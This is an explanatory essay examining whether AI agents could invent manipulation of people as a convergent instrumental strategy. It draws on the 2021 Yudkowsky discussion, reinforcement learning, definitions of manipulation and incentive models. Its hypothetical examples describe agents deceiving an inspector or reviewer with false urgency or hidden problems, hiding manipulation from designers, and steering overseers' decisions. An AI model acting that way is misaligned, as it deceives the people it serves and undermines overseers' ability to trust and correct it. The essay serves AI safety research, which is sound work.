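# Manipulating people as a convergent instrumental strategy: can an AI agent discover it without being rewarded for it?

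## The question and where it was put

In AI safety research, a convergent instrumental strategy is a way of acting that helps achieve many different goals. Earning money is a human example, since it helps both someone who wants to write novels and someone who wants to sail round the world. Some researchers think manipulating people is such a strategy for AI agents. Manipulation is, roughly, influence that works by bypassing or impairing a person's deliberation, though the definition is disputed. If these researchers are right, an AI system could arrive at manipulation by working out that it would help, even if nobody designed it to manipulate and it was never rewarded in training for manipulating anyone. Developers would then need to do more than stop rewarding manipulation to prevent it.

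### The exchange of September 2021

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, put this claim to a group of invitees in an online chat in early September 2021. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded, published the transcript on 11 November as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (MIRI, 2021). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with abilities as broad as a person's. Nearly every other speaker appears only as "Anonymous". The replies about manipulation read like one person's, but several people may have written them. Here, "the participant" means whoever was answering.

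The subject came up during a group discussion of whether an AGI well past human ability would go on to improve itself very fast. Yudkowsky described a possible exception, an AGI that was superhuman at designing proteins and microscopic machines but worse than a human at psychological manipulation, because its makers had asked it not to think much about that. The participant found this sensible and added that an AGI would probably have little inclination to manipulate people unless somebody had built it for that purpose.

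Yudkowsky disagreed. He wrote that manipulating humans is a convergent instrumental strategy for anything that accurately models, "even at quite low resolution", what people are and how they fit into the wider world.

The participant said yes, but added that this was beside the point. People who build even mildly powerful systems have to guard against manipulation anyway, and they should screen out any strong impulse towards it. Yudkowsky expected this screening to fail once the system became much more capable, because it would model its overseers and find manipulative actions that they could not recognise as manipulative. He compared the screening to teaching a young AI that 2 + 2 = 5 in special contexts, an analogy that bears on whether such training lasts.

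The participant replied, "This is true if it is rewarding to manipulate humans." They added that manipulation did not seem so easy when people were on the lookout for it, and that a system that had seemed to follow human wishes was unlikely to switch suddenly and without earlier signs.

Yudkowsky then restated his claim as a proposition to accept or reject. He proposed that a "general consequence-modeling-and-searching algorithm" will seek out ways to manipulate humans even if none of its randomly generated actions ever happened to be manipulative, succeed and get reinforced. In his words, "It invents the strategy de novo by imagining the results".

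The participant partly agreed. They said an AGI would "of course" create strategies de novo, but whether it would look for ways to manipulate people depended on the goals its designers had given it. They accepted that manipulation would help with many goals and that some of it, such as marketing, might suit the makers. But a system could be good at manipulating people and still leave its creators and their directives alone. The participant did not accept that an AGI would generally try to manipulate its makers' high-level goals, because the designers would probably catch such a glaring fault early.

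Yudkowsky replied that stamping out such strategies in a system too weak to be dangerous would not keep them out of a smarter one, and that a smart enough system would also have reason to hide what it was doing. He said little more, writing that he did not know whether he should explain at that point why manipulating humans is convergent, and the next speaker raised a different proposal. The MIRI transcript therefore contains a confident assertion and several objections to it, but very little of the argument that would settle the matter.

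Some of the disagreement also depends on the meaning of "rewarding". It can mean that manipulative acts earned reward during training, or that manipulation would serve whatever the agent is now pursuing. In his restatement, Yudkowsky denies that the claim requires manipulation to have been rewarded in training. The participant's remark about goals concerns what the agent is now pursuing, and a person could accept both the remark and the restatement.

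### Learning from reward, and planning

The chat took for granted a vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by means of numerical scores. Kevin Murphy's book-length overview, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), sets it out in the standard way. An agent receives observations from an environment and chooses actions by means of a policy, which is a rule that takes what the agent has observed and gives back an action. A reward function R assigns a number to each action in each state of the world. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total:

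V = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

Here s stands for states, a for actions, and E for the average over everything chance might do.

In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. Gradient descent is the procedure that adjusts them. It calculates, for every parameter at once, which way a small change would improve the score, moves them all a little in that direction, and repeats. One classic version, called REINFORCE, works like this. The agent in situation h takes action a, and total reward G follows. The parameters θ then change by

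Δθ = α · G · ∇ log π(a | h)

where α is a small step size, π(a | h) is the probability that the policy gave to that action, and the gradient term is the direction in which the action becomes more probable. If G is large and positive, the agent becomes more likely to do the same again. That is reinforcement.

An action a contributes a term to that formula only if the agent has taken it. The probability of an action the agent has never taken can still rise if it depends on the same parameters as actions that were rewarded, and critics of Yudkowsky's picture can emphasize this. In its purest form, this sort of agent repeats and recombines what worked.

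A planning agent also has a world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, complains that people use the term for very different things. Zhu's own definition is broad and covers whatever a system has learned about how its surroundings are arranged or how they change, provided this helps it to understand them, predict them or choose what to do. For manipulation, the most important part is predicting what follows from an action. Zhu also points out that a model need not reproduce every detail of its object. A model of the atmosphere can be good enough for forecasting while leaving out nearly everything about the air. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to people when he writes of "low resolution".

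With such a model the agent can search. It generates candidate plans, predicts the results of each, scores the results and keeps the best. In symbols, it looks for the plan p with the highest value of

Σ P(o | p) · U(o)

where the sum runs over possible outcomes o, P is the probability that the world model gives to an outcome if the agent follows the plan, and U measures how well that outcome meets the agent's objective. Nothing in the expression depends on whether anyone has ever carried out p. This is the formal core of "de novo".

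Suppose an AI agent must get a building project started by June, and the project needs an inspector's signature. In training, the agent was rewarded when the forms it filled in were accepted. If it only repeats what was reinforced, it will fill in forms. But suppose it also has a world model with one crude generalization, that officials sign faster when they think they will be blamed for a delay. If the agent searches over possible messages, it can now give a high score to one that makes the inspector believe this, true or false, even though it has never sent a similar message. The search might still not find that message, or something in the agent's training might rule it out.

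Some real systems are both repeaters and planners. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) applies that term only to methods that use a model and also store a learned solution, such as a policy. Many researchers include AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go. Planning can also happen well before the agent acts. *A Look at Value-Based Decision-Time vs. Background Planning Methods Across Different Settings* (2022) distinguishes planning at the moment of choice from "background" planning, in which the agent uses simulated experience to keep improving its stored estimates of what is worth doing. An agent trained in the second way could learn a habit of manipulation entirely from simulated experience. It would have learned the habit through something very like reinforcement, even though no manipulative act in the real world had been reinforced.

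Yudkowsky said in the same chat that he expected an AGI to look more like MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game, than like GPT-3, the text predictor that OpenAI released in 2020. Language models have since become agents, with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added to text prediction. Zhu treats them as implicit world models. Their training text describes many actions and their results, so a model can learn something about consequences by learning to predict the text, though that isn't the training objective.

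*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent that comes close enough to the best achievable performance, over a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof recovers that model from the agent's policy, given the goals it is pursuing. The error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agent can handle, meaning how far ahead they require it to reason. This proof assumes that the agent can observe its environment completely. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments with hidden information and chance, which are much closer to any setting with people in it.

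The theorem supports Yudkowsky less than its title suggests. It shows that the agent's policy contains the information needed to simulate the environment, but not that the agent uses this information to compare plans it has never tried. Saying that its designers never gave it a world model is therefore a poor defence of a capable agent. But having a world model does not make a system a consequence-modelling agent, one that predicts the results of its possible actions and chooses by those predictions.

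### Bostrom's thesis

The other half of Yudkowsky's phrase, "convergent instrumental", comes from an older argument. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it leads to something else. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that almost any final goal could go together with almost any level of intelligence. His instrumental convergence thesis is that advanced AI would be somewhat predictable even so, because attaining some instrumental goals raises an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and in a wide range of situations. Many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

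That argument goes from "this would help an agent" to "the agent will pursue it." The inference depends on the agent noticing that the thing would help, which Bostrom thinks becomes more likely as intelligence increases. It also depends on the benefit outweighing the downsides of pursuing it. He notes, for instance, that an agent with access to reliable experts may have little use for more knowledge of its own.

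Bostrom discusses five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology, and resources. Manipulating people is not among them. He also warns that we can predict that agents would pursue these goals but not which specific actions they would choose, since an agent may think of methods that would not readily occur to us. Yudkowsky goes further by claiming that one kind of method, manipulating people, is also convergent. The natural way to connect the two claims is that people control much of what Bostrom's agents would want, including the off switch, but this needs a separate argument that Bostrom's thesis does not supply.

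One of Bostrom's footnotes bears on the participant's talk of "impulses". Steve Omohundro, who wrote the pioneering papers on this subject and joined the 2021 chat under his own name, had used "basic drives" to mean tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug. He observes that people have no drive to file tax returns, yet most of them have good instrumental reasons to file. If manipulation is instrumental in this sense, a designer who looks for an urge to manipulate may find only a goal, some beliefs about people and an ability to plan, all of which the agent's makers wanted it to have.

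### Four premises

Yudkowsky's proposition assumes an algorithm that models consequences and searches. Even with that assumption, the argument needs four premises to reach manipulation, and the sections below test them in turn.

1. **Influencing people pays.** The agent's objective would be better met if it changed what some person believes, wants or does. This is an incentive to influence, and it can exist whether or not the agent ever acts on it. To reach manipulation, as opposed to honest persuasion, the premise has to be stronger: bypassing someone's judgement must at least sometimes beat giving them good reasons, after the risk of getting caught.
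2. **A coarse model of people suffices.** An agent can discover that influence pays, and find a form of it that works, from a few regularities about what people control and what they respond to. If it took a detailed psychology, the claim would apply only to much more capable systems.
3. **Search can produce the untried strategy.** The planning process has to generate a manipulative plan in the first place, and then score it correctly, with no earlier success to copy. A plan that never comes up as a candidate never gets a score.
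4. **Nothing learned in training blocks it.** Training may have left the agent with a disposition against manipulation, a trained-in prohibition. The claim needs this to be absent, or too shallow to hold when a manipulative plan looks best. Yudkowsky's word for a shallow one is "patch".

The participant agreed with more of this than the tone of the exchange suggests. They accepted outright that an AGI would invent strategies, and they agreed that manipulation is useful for many goals, with a reservation about which people an agent would have reason to manipulate. Nobody in the chat disputed that a coarse model is enough. Most of the disagreement was therefore about the trained-in prohibition and the participant's confidence that designers would notice a failure while they could still fix it.

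## What counts as manipulation, and as being rewarded for it

The participant in the 2021 chat gave marketing as an example of manipulation that an AI's makers might welcome, but under several definitions, honest marketing isn't manipulation. Two people could therefore agree on everything an AI agent would do and still disagree about whether it would manipulate anyone. "Rewarded for it" is just as ambiguous, because an agent can be rewarded for an act, for a similar one, or for the skills used to perform the act.

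### A definition that leaves out intent

*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) discusses three main philosophical accounts of manipulation and finds problems with each. The first treats manipulation as influence that bypasses rational deliberation. It is hard to say what counts as bypassing deliberation, and graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking seem to bypass it without obviously being manipulative. The second treats manipulation as trickery that leaves the person with a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or a misplaced fear, but this omits charm, peer pressure and emotional blackmail. The third treats it as pressure, where the manipulator makes refusing worse for the person, but this omits some kinds of trickery.

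Kenton and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, combined the three. They were writing about language agents, meaning AI systems that act only by producing text. On their definition, such an agent's communication is manipulative if:

1. a person registers something from the agent; and
2. the person responds in a way that
   - benefits the agent, and
   - results from bypassed deliberation, from a faulty mental state, or from pressure, meaning that the person faces a cost from the agent for not doing what it says.

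They deliberately left intent out of the definition because nobody has a settled way to tell whether an AI system intends anything, and they wanted researchers to be able to apply the definition anyway. They also cite the philosopher Baron, who argues that even a human manipulator need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. For example, a man who sulks until his family gives in may never have thought of sulking as a tactic.

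The benefit condition partly replaces a test of intent, since it is meant to distinguish systematic manipulation from mere error. It is often unclear what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator, but with an AI agent, researchers can often check whether the person's response lowered the loss or raised the reward. Kenton and colleagues also allow the benefit to be judged by whatever objective the agent seems to pursue outside its training conditions.

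This doesn't exclude every honest mistake. Suppose a scheduling assistant misreads a date and tells a user that registration closes tonight, and the user rushes to accept the course it suggested. If the assistant's objective counts accepted suggestions, the mistake meets every condition. Its authors admit that the definition also covers stories that play on the emotions and jokes that work by making someone briefly believe something false. They accept some of this breadth because, for safety, they would rather know about all such behaviour and then decide which of it matters.

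### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four properties that a definition of manipulation might require. They find difficulties with each and do not settle on one definition.

A system has an *incentive* for a behaviour, in their sense, if that behaviour would increase its reward or decrease its loss during training. A system may lack the data or ability to act on an incentive, and it may also manipulate without one. For example, a neural network with random parameters could produce a highly manipulative message by luck, though this is extremely improbable. This definition concerns training, but an agent's objective afterwards may differ from what training rewarded. Someone could therefore accept that an agent now has an incentive to influence people and still deny that it had one in training.

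Carroll and colleagues say a system has *intent* if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. Without this requirement, a definition of manipulation would cover an agent that tries random actions during training and once happens to send a manipulative message. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, want to keep intent for the same reason. But researchers do not agree on how to measure it. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner propose, roughly, that an agent intends an action if it performed the action, had alternatives, and expected the action to do at least as well as any of them, according to its own world model and measure of value. A planner that always chooses the plan it scores highest meets this test by construction. The dispute over intent is therefore less of a problem for Yudkowsky's imagined agent than for most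 existing systems, whose world models researchers cannot simply read.

*Covertness* is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who knows about the influence has been persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. This conflicts with the pressure condition above. A chatbot that openly threatens to stop talking to a lonely user unless he renews his subscription is manipulating him by Kenton and colleagues' definition but coercing him by Carroll and colleagues'. It is also unclear what the person has to be unaware of. Many people know that a recommender system chooses their videos but not how it chooses them.

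The last property is *harm*. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people tend to leave defaults alone. This bypasses deliberation, but many people would call the result good. Judging harm also requires guessing how the person would have changed without the influence. Yet a definition that ignores harm and counts every intentional influence would include a program that chooses the order of a student's maths exercises to change what the student believes about maths.

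A later Google DeepMind paper, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), deals with this by separating two kinds of harm. Manipulation always harms people as a process, because it fails to respect their ability to decide for themselves, and it may also lead to a harmful outcome. The European Union's AI Act focuses on outcomes, prohibiting manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The paper also brings back something like intent by defining manipulation as *deliberately* circumventing or weakening someone's capacity to reason. Rational persuasion, by contrast, succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it.

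### Whether counsel differs from manipulation

All these definitions depend on distinguishing influence that respects a person's judgement from influence that bypasses it. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of hypothetical AI that resembles the human brain, doubts that any principled line exists between the two. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he begins by observing that people's goals are partly undecided, and that both good advice and brainwashing can change them.

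People have an intuition about how manipulation differs from counsel. If Bob lies to you about what a button does and you press it, we attribute the press to Bob's will, not yours. Byrnes thinks this intuition treats the will as having no causes of its own. Real desires do have causes, and other people are often among them. If we trace those causes back far enough, counsel and manipulation are both outside events that changed what a person wanted. He adds that much of the remaining difference is approval, since we tend to call influence "counsel" when we like it and "manipulation" when we don't.

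Byrnes also considers several ways to repair the distinction. An AI could leave people's desires as they would have been if it had done nothing. Max Harms, who also writes about AI alignment, proposed this as a stopgap but acknowledged that it would discourage helpful conversation too. An AI could instead steer people only towards what they would conclude after unlimited reflection. Byrnes takes this more seriously, but he doubts that such reflection has a definite result, and he doesn't know how to train his kind of AI to want it. A third possibility is an AI that provides information without caring what people end up believing. He objects that nobody explains a strange and difficult idea well without caring whether the listener understands it. His current guess is that manipulation has no precise definition that would be useful for aligning AI.

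The best reply is to hold the person's goals fixed. One commenter on the post describes deception without mentioning free will. In this description, a person and an AI have different preferences, and the AI communicates falsehoods or half-truths that predictably give the person mistaken beliefs. The person then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves the AI. Harms makes a similar distinction in the comments. He is happy for an AI to change his plan to go to a shop by telling him it is closed, but he does not want it to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. After this exchange, Byrnes added a note to the post saying that his point about true facts might be overstated.

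The reply works only if an agent doesn't change people's ultimate goals. Another commenter suggests asking whether someone would trust the process that leads their future self to think differently. Most people would trust an evening of reading and distrust heroin or gaslighting. But the commenter expects a full account of which processes are legitimate to be as complicated as human values, so Byrnes's argument mostly holds for changes to ultimate goals.

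The blurred line around goals matters less for Yudkowsky's claim than it might seem, because the plain cases of manipulation don't depend on it. An agent that needs a signature, a password or another week before somebody turns it off doesn't have to change anyone's deepest values. It needs one action from one person, and a false belief may be enough to get it.

Another test, suggested in the comments, is whether the result would differ for a different listener. An AI that wants a future full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments until both horse lovers and horse haters agree to one, so an observer could predict the result without knowing who was listening. Advice should lead different people to different choices. The test is useful for decisions that should depend on what the person wants, but it fails for plain facts, because a good maths tutor brings every student to the same answer.

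### Four hard cases

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), which studies manipulative conversations with language models, would treat a clearly labeled advertisement that makes only true claims as persuasion, because the advertisement openly argues for something that people can judge on the merits. The paper defines manipulation as covertly serving an objective that the user has not consented to and has no reason to suspect. This definition depends heavily on context. An AI assistant that makes the same claims in the same words while secretly promoting the product is manipulating a user who believes it is neutral. Kenton and colleagues' definition depends more on how the message works. It would not count a price comparison as manipulation, but it could count an honest advertisement that makes people buy out of loneliness.

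Selective truth is harder to classify, and a rule against false statements would miss it. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who tells you about real, recent crashes because they don't want you to board a plane. You now overestimate the danger, which is a faulty mental state, so the definition in *Alignment of Language Agents* covers this case. In a subtler case, suppose a traveller overestimates the danger of both trains and planes, and an agent that wants her to take the train corrects her only about trains. Each of her estimates is now at least as accurate as before, but her comparison between them is worse, and the agent chose its facts for that reason.

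The definitions nearly agree about a false claim of urgency. Suppose the agent that needs a building inspector's signature tells him, untruly, that his office will close the file tonight. The inspector acquires a false belief, has less time to think, and doesn't know what the agent is doing, and the agent benefits. Only the harm is in doubt. If the permit was in order and he would have signed on Friday anyway, the lie has made very little difference to him. Akbulut and colleagues would still say that the process itself harmed him, while a test that required significant harm would probably not be met.

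The last case is an agent that changes what people do without representing that it does so. A recommender system may learn that posts with certain features get more clicks and rank them higher, without representing users or their anger. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that this helped angry content spread on social media, though they think other causes also contributed. If the anger bypasses users' judgement, the system is manipulative by Kenton and colleagues' definition, but not by Akbulut and colleagues', because it does nothing deliberately.

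We can classify such a system in two ways without finding an intention inside it. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests taking the intention from the designer, the product or the user, or inferring it from foreseeable effects. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses the philosopher Klenk's account, on which manipulation is influence that aims to be effective but is not explained by an aim of revealing reasons. We can apply this account to the function of a method of influence without asking what the system intends. If a ranking method exists to get clicks, and showing people reasons is no part of its function, its influence is manipulative on this account.

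Yudkowsky's planning agent is more like the recommender than it seems. If its model of people is coarse, it may represent only that officials who expect blame sign sooner. The agent would choose its message for the effect on the inspector, so it would intend to influence him. But if its model doesn't represent his deliberation, it can't intend to bypass it. A definition that required an intention to bypass deliberation would therefore not count this as manipulation, simply because the agent knew so little psychology. For Yudkowsky's claim, a better definition would require that the message actually bypasses or impairs the person's judgement, and that the agent chose it for its effect on what the person would do.

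Even this can be hard to check. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may categorize the world differently from people, so that its planning does not look like planning to change someone's mind even when it has that result.

### Five training histories

Now suppose five agents each send the inspector the same message, falsely saying that his superiors blame him for the delay. Each agent has a different history, and for each there is a sense in which nobody ever rewarded it for manipulation.

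*Direct reinforcement* is the simplest history. This agent spent its training writing to officials, real or simulated. Sometimes it told an official that he would take the blame, he signed, and the reward made such messages more frequent. The reward function depended only on signatures, so the developers can truthfully say that they never set out to reward manipulation, but the manipulative messages still earned reward. Kenton and colleagues report a similar real case, in which a negotiation agent that Lewis and colleagues built in 2017 learned deception by bargaining against itself, though nobody had designed it to deceive.

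In *reinforcement of a similar act*, the agent never wrote to an official in training. It sold hotel rooms, and it earned more reward when it falsely told customers that somebody else was about to take the last one. This rewarded it for hurrying people with false claims, which can make the message to the inspector more likely because the same parameters produce both behaviors. It is hard to decide which acts count as similar. Nearly every agent has been rewarded for the act if it is described as "sending a message", but none has if it is described as "telling this inspector about this delay". A reasonable standard is to count an earlier act as similar if the reward for it would make the agent likely to send the message out of habit, without planning.

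Another agent had only *reinforcement of general skills*. It trained on delivery routes, computer programs and board games, and was rewarded whenever a plan worked. Separately, it learned by predicting dates in old permit records that officials sign sooner when they expect blame. It was never rewarded for influencing a person. But training did strengthen the computation that produced the message, which finds obstacles to a goal and looks for ways to remove them. A critic could say that this amounts to rewarding manipulation in advance. Yudkowsky could accept that, since his restatement rules out only the reinforcement of manipulative acts.

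*Imitation* involves no reward in the usual sense. This agent learned to predict text that included novels, sales manuals and emails from impatient builders. Where the text was manipulative, training made manipulative sentences more probable, so it encouraged manipulation even though nobody rewarded the agent for it. This is why Carroll and colleagues say that researchers must examine the whole training setup, including the data, and not just the objective. They add that manipulation can be too subtle for developers to filter out of the data easily.

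Imitation can lead to the message in two ways. The agent may write it without planning anything, because impatient builders write like that. Or it may have read that blame makes officials hurry, and chosen the message because it predicted that blame would work on the inspector. In the second case, the strategy is *de novo* in the sense that the agent has never been reinforced for using it. But Yudkowsky's claim that the agent "invents" the strategy overstates its originality, because the agent got the idea from something it read.

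The fifth agent has none of these histories. Programmers wrote its search procedure by hand and gave it a table of how quickly officials sign under various conditions, including when they expect blame. It scores every message it can assemble and sends the best. No reward has ever changed it, so in the training sense it has never been rewarded for manipulation or anything else. Manipulation is still rewarding for it in the sense that the participant's remark about goals suggests, because the manipulative message serves its objective best. A network with random parameters that manipulated someone by luck would also lack these histories, but it would have no strategy either.

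Direct reinforcement can't explain the first time an agent manipulates someone, because the reward comes only afterwards. That first time must come from chance, a similar act, imitation or planning. If it happened by chance, it doesn't support Yudkowsky's claim, however often the agent repeats the act later.

Real systems usually have several of these histories at once. A language-model agent has typically been trained by imitation and rewarded for general skills, and it may also have been rewarded for pleasing the people who rated its answers. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this last kind of reward could explain why language models often sound authoritative when they are wrong, since a confident tone may have fooled the raters. When such a model manipulates someone, the act alone does not show which part of its training was responsible. The clearest evidence for Yudkowsky's proposition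 would come from agents rewarded only for general skills or not rewarded at all. For an agent with a more mixed history, researchers would need signs that it predicted the effect on the person and chose the message because of that prediction.

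## Why influencing people helps with most goals

Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* gives the argument he left out of the 2021 chat. If an AGI has any goal that involves interacting with its programmers or users, then by default it has an instrumental incentive to optimise them too. This means pushing them towards whatever state serves the goal, just as it would adjust any other part of its surroundings.

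He gives two examples. An AGI that wants to improve itself also wants its programmers not to interfere. An AGI that takes instructions from users will expect to succeed more often if those users give it easier instructions. The second is more surprising because this AGI only aims to do what people ask. Suppose a user is deciding whether to request a full audit of some accounts or a quick check. If the agent scores its plans by how likely it is to complete whatever the user requests, a plan that includes a remark making the quick check sound sufficient will score higher.

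"By default" means unless someone has specifically built the agent to avoid this. The argument is short because it doesn't treat people as a special case. A planner looks for ways to improve every step toward its goal, and some of those steps involve people.

### What convergence requires

Even if influencing people would help an agent, it may not be a convergent instrumental strategy. *Instrumental convergence*, a page on Arbital, an explanatory website for which Yudkowsky wrote many pages, gives a stricter test. It considers many different goals and the policy that would best serve each one. A strategy is convergent if the best policy uses it for most of those goals.

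A rougher version of the same test gives one possible meaning of "most goals". It starts with every computer program between 20 and 1,000 bits long, treats each as a rule for scoring outcomes, and excludes those that would take too long to compute. A set of policies X is convergent if, for at least 90% of the remaining goals, the best policy that can be found seems to be in X. Arbital calls the 90% arbitrary, and nobody could actually do the count, so the test serves as a way to organise a judgement.

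Strategy X has to be better than the best alternative, not just better than doing nothing. For someone who wants to get to San Francisco, buying a $20,000 plane ticket is better than staying at home, but it isn't part of the best plan if another seller charges $400. For the same reason, a broad strategy like "acquire resources" is more likely to pass the test than a narrow one like "acquire resources by mining them with pickaxes".

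Influencing people is a very broad category of strategy. It excludes only policies that leave every person's beliefs, wants and actions unchanged, and few goals are best served that way in a world run by people. But it also includes asking a shop assistant where the milk is. Manipulation is a much narrower category. An agent that manipulates nobody can still persuade people honestly, do better work, find a different person to ask, or manage without anyone's permission. Yudkowsky's paragraph makes a good case that influencing people helps with most goals, but more argument is needed to show that manipulating them does.

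### Paths through a person

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a precise way to ask whether an agent could have a reason to influence something. It uses a causal influence diagram, in which one node is the agent's decision, other nodes are its utility (how well its objective is met), and the rest are features of the environment. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second.

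The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a feature X if, for every optimal policy π*,

E[ U with X as it would be under decision d ] ≠ E[ U ]

Both averages assume that the agent follows π*. In the left one, only X changes, taking the value that some decision d would have given it, and everything else stays the same. The incentive exists if the agent's choice of d would matter to its utility when that choice could affect only X.

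Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to utility. In their example, a recommender system chooses posts, the posts change a user's opinions, and the opinions affect how often the user clicks. The system may therefore have a reason to change the opinions, for instance because a more emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. It has no such incentive to change the opinions the user held beforehand, since the posts can't affect those.

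Now take an agent that reports on its work to a reviewer, who decides whether a project goes ahead. The path is

message → reviewer's belief → reviewer's decision → outcome

The belief and the decision both lie on the path from the agent's choice to its goal, so the diagram allows an incentive on each. Nearly any agent that answers to people has a diagram like this. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) adds that intention requires the same kind of path, because if nothing leads from the agent's choice to the belief, the agent cannot cause the belief, intentionally or otherwise.

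A missing path rules the incentive out, but a path that is present shows only that some way of filling in the numbers would create one. Everitt and colleagues say that their results can't compare how strong different incentives are. The criterion also detects influence in general, and an honest report reaches the outcome by the same path as a deceptive one, so we need numbers to find out when deception does better.

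### The approval example

Suppose that an honest report wins the reviewer's approval with probability 0.6. A message that steers the reviewer, by hiding a problem or inventing a deadline, wins it with probability 0.9. Steering costs the agent 0.6, for the effort of keeping the story straight and the risk of exposure later. Approval is worth V to the agent, in the same units. The agent can then expect

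honest report: 0.6V
steering: 0.9V − 0.6

Steering is better when 0.3V is more than 0.6, which means V is more than 2. If V is spread evenly from 0 to 10 across possible goals, steering is better for 80% of them.

An agent can have an incentive to influence someone without acting on it. An agent with V equal to 1, for example, expects 0.6 from honesty and 0.3 from steering, so it reports honestly. But it would expect 0.9 if the reviewer came to hold the steered belief at no cost to the agent, so by the definition above it has an instrumental control incentive on the reviewer's belief. Every agent with V above 0 has this incentive, but only those with V above 2 steer the reviewer.

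The 80% depends heavily on the range from 0 to 10, which has nothing behind it. Other assumptions about how V varies across goals give very different answers:

| How V varies across goals | Share for which steering is better |
|---|---|
| Evenly from 0 to 100 | 98% |
| Evenly from 0 to 10 | 80% |
| Many small values, few large ones (exponential), average 5 | 67% |
| Evenly from 0 to 4 | 50% |
| Half the goals don't depend on approval; the rest evenly from 0 to 10 | 40% |
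| Exponential, average 1 | 14% |
| Evenly from 0 to 2 | 0% |

Even the original 80% is below Arbital's threshold of 90%. A uniform distribution starting at 0 would reach that threshold only if it extended to at least 20.

Whether steering is worthwhile depends as much on the reviewer as on the agent's goals. The 2021 participant said that manipulation is harder when people are on the lookout for it. If a wary reviewer cuts the success rate of steering to 0.75 and doubles its cost to 1.2, steering is worthwhile only when V is above 8, or for 20% of goals in the original range. If the reviewer is not wary, but would nearly always refuse what the agent wants when well informed, an honest report might succeed with probability 0.1. Steering is then worthwhile whenever V is above 0.75, or for 92.5% of goals in the same range. The incentive is therefore greatest when the agent's goal conflicts with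 what the reviewer wants, which is also when manipulation would do the most harm.

Even if manipulation is rarely worthwhile on any one occasion, it can be likely to be worthwhile at least once over many occasions. This matters because a policy covers everything the agent does, so it belongs to "manipulate somebody" if it contains even one manipulative act. In the exponential case with an average of 1, steering is worthwhile on only 14% of occasions. But if the agent needs 20 approvals and the stakes vary independently from one to the next, steering is worthwhile at least once about 95% of the time. That figure is probably too high, because an agent that gets caught once may lose the later approvals as well, and a good planner would take that into account.

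### Goals drawn at random

Every row of that table assumes that approval never makes things worse for the agent. Philosophers who have examined instrumental convergence object to this kind of assumption, though mostly when it is made about survival and resources.

Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and supposes that we know nothing about her desires. We should then treat them as a random draw from all possible desires, with no outcome expected to satisfy her better than any other. Gallow proves that for any two acts A and B, Sia is as likely to prefer A to B as B to A. If her only choices are honest reporting and steering, the 80% becomes 50%. The fixed cost of 0.6 doesn't change this result because, as Gallow points out, a cost is just something an agent doesn't want. Assuming that steering has a low cost therefore assumes something about Sia's desires.

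If the cost stays at 0.6 but V is spread evenly from −10 to 10, half the goals are better served if the reviewer says no. Suppose the agent also has a third option, a message that makes the reviewer reject the project with probability 0.9. Steering towards approval is then best for 40% of goals and steering towards rejection for 44%. Nobody could predict which way the agent would push without knowing its goal, but it would try to influence the reviewer for 84% of goals.

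We can also draw Sia's goals entirely at random, with the same three options and no fixed penalty. Gallow shows that Sia is then somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In his model, the spread of values that an act might have for Sia is proportional to √(Σp²), where the p's are the probabilities of the act's possible outcomes. This is 0.72 for the honest report, with its 60–40 odds, and 0.91 for either kind of steering, with odds of 90–10. A wider spread gives an act a greater chance of being the best option. The honest report is best for about 31% of random goals, and each kind of steering for about 34%, so the bias towards controlling the reviewer is tiny. Steering is best about two thirds of the time mainly because two of the three options are steering.

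Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's present desires and one towards acts that allow more choices later. People might rewrite Sia's desires or close off her options, but Gallow warns against concluding that she would therefore act against them. People may also help to satisfy her desires, and a world with other agents in it may present her with more choices.

One of his counterexamples to convergence works less well for influence than for resources. If Sia's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources or inventing technology would only delay her. But if there is a queue at the checkout, she could get the milk to you sooner by telling the people in front of her that it is for a sick child. Small goals don't need much wealth or power, but many still depend on other people's cooperation.

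The best reply to the assumption that goals are drawn at random is that AI agents don't get their goals that way. Developers train them to do jobs that people want done, and most such jobs are easier if the people in charge approve. Gallow considers it a fair concern that training makes some desires more likely than others, but sets it aside. However, anyone who gives this reply is no longer arguing from nearly all possible goals and has to say which goals training produces. That question is covered in "The case that strategies come from training".

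### Better than what?

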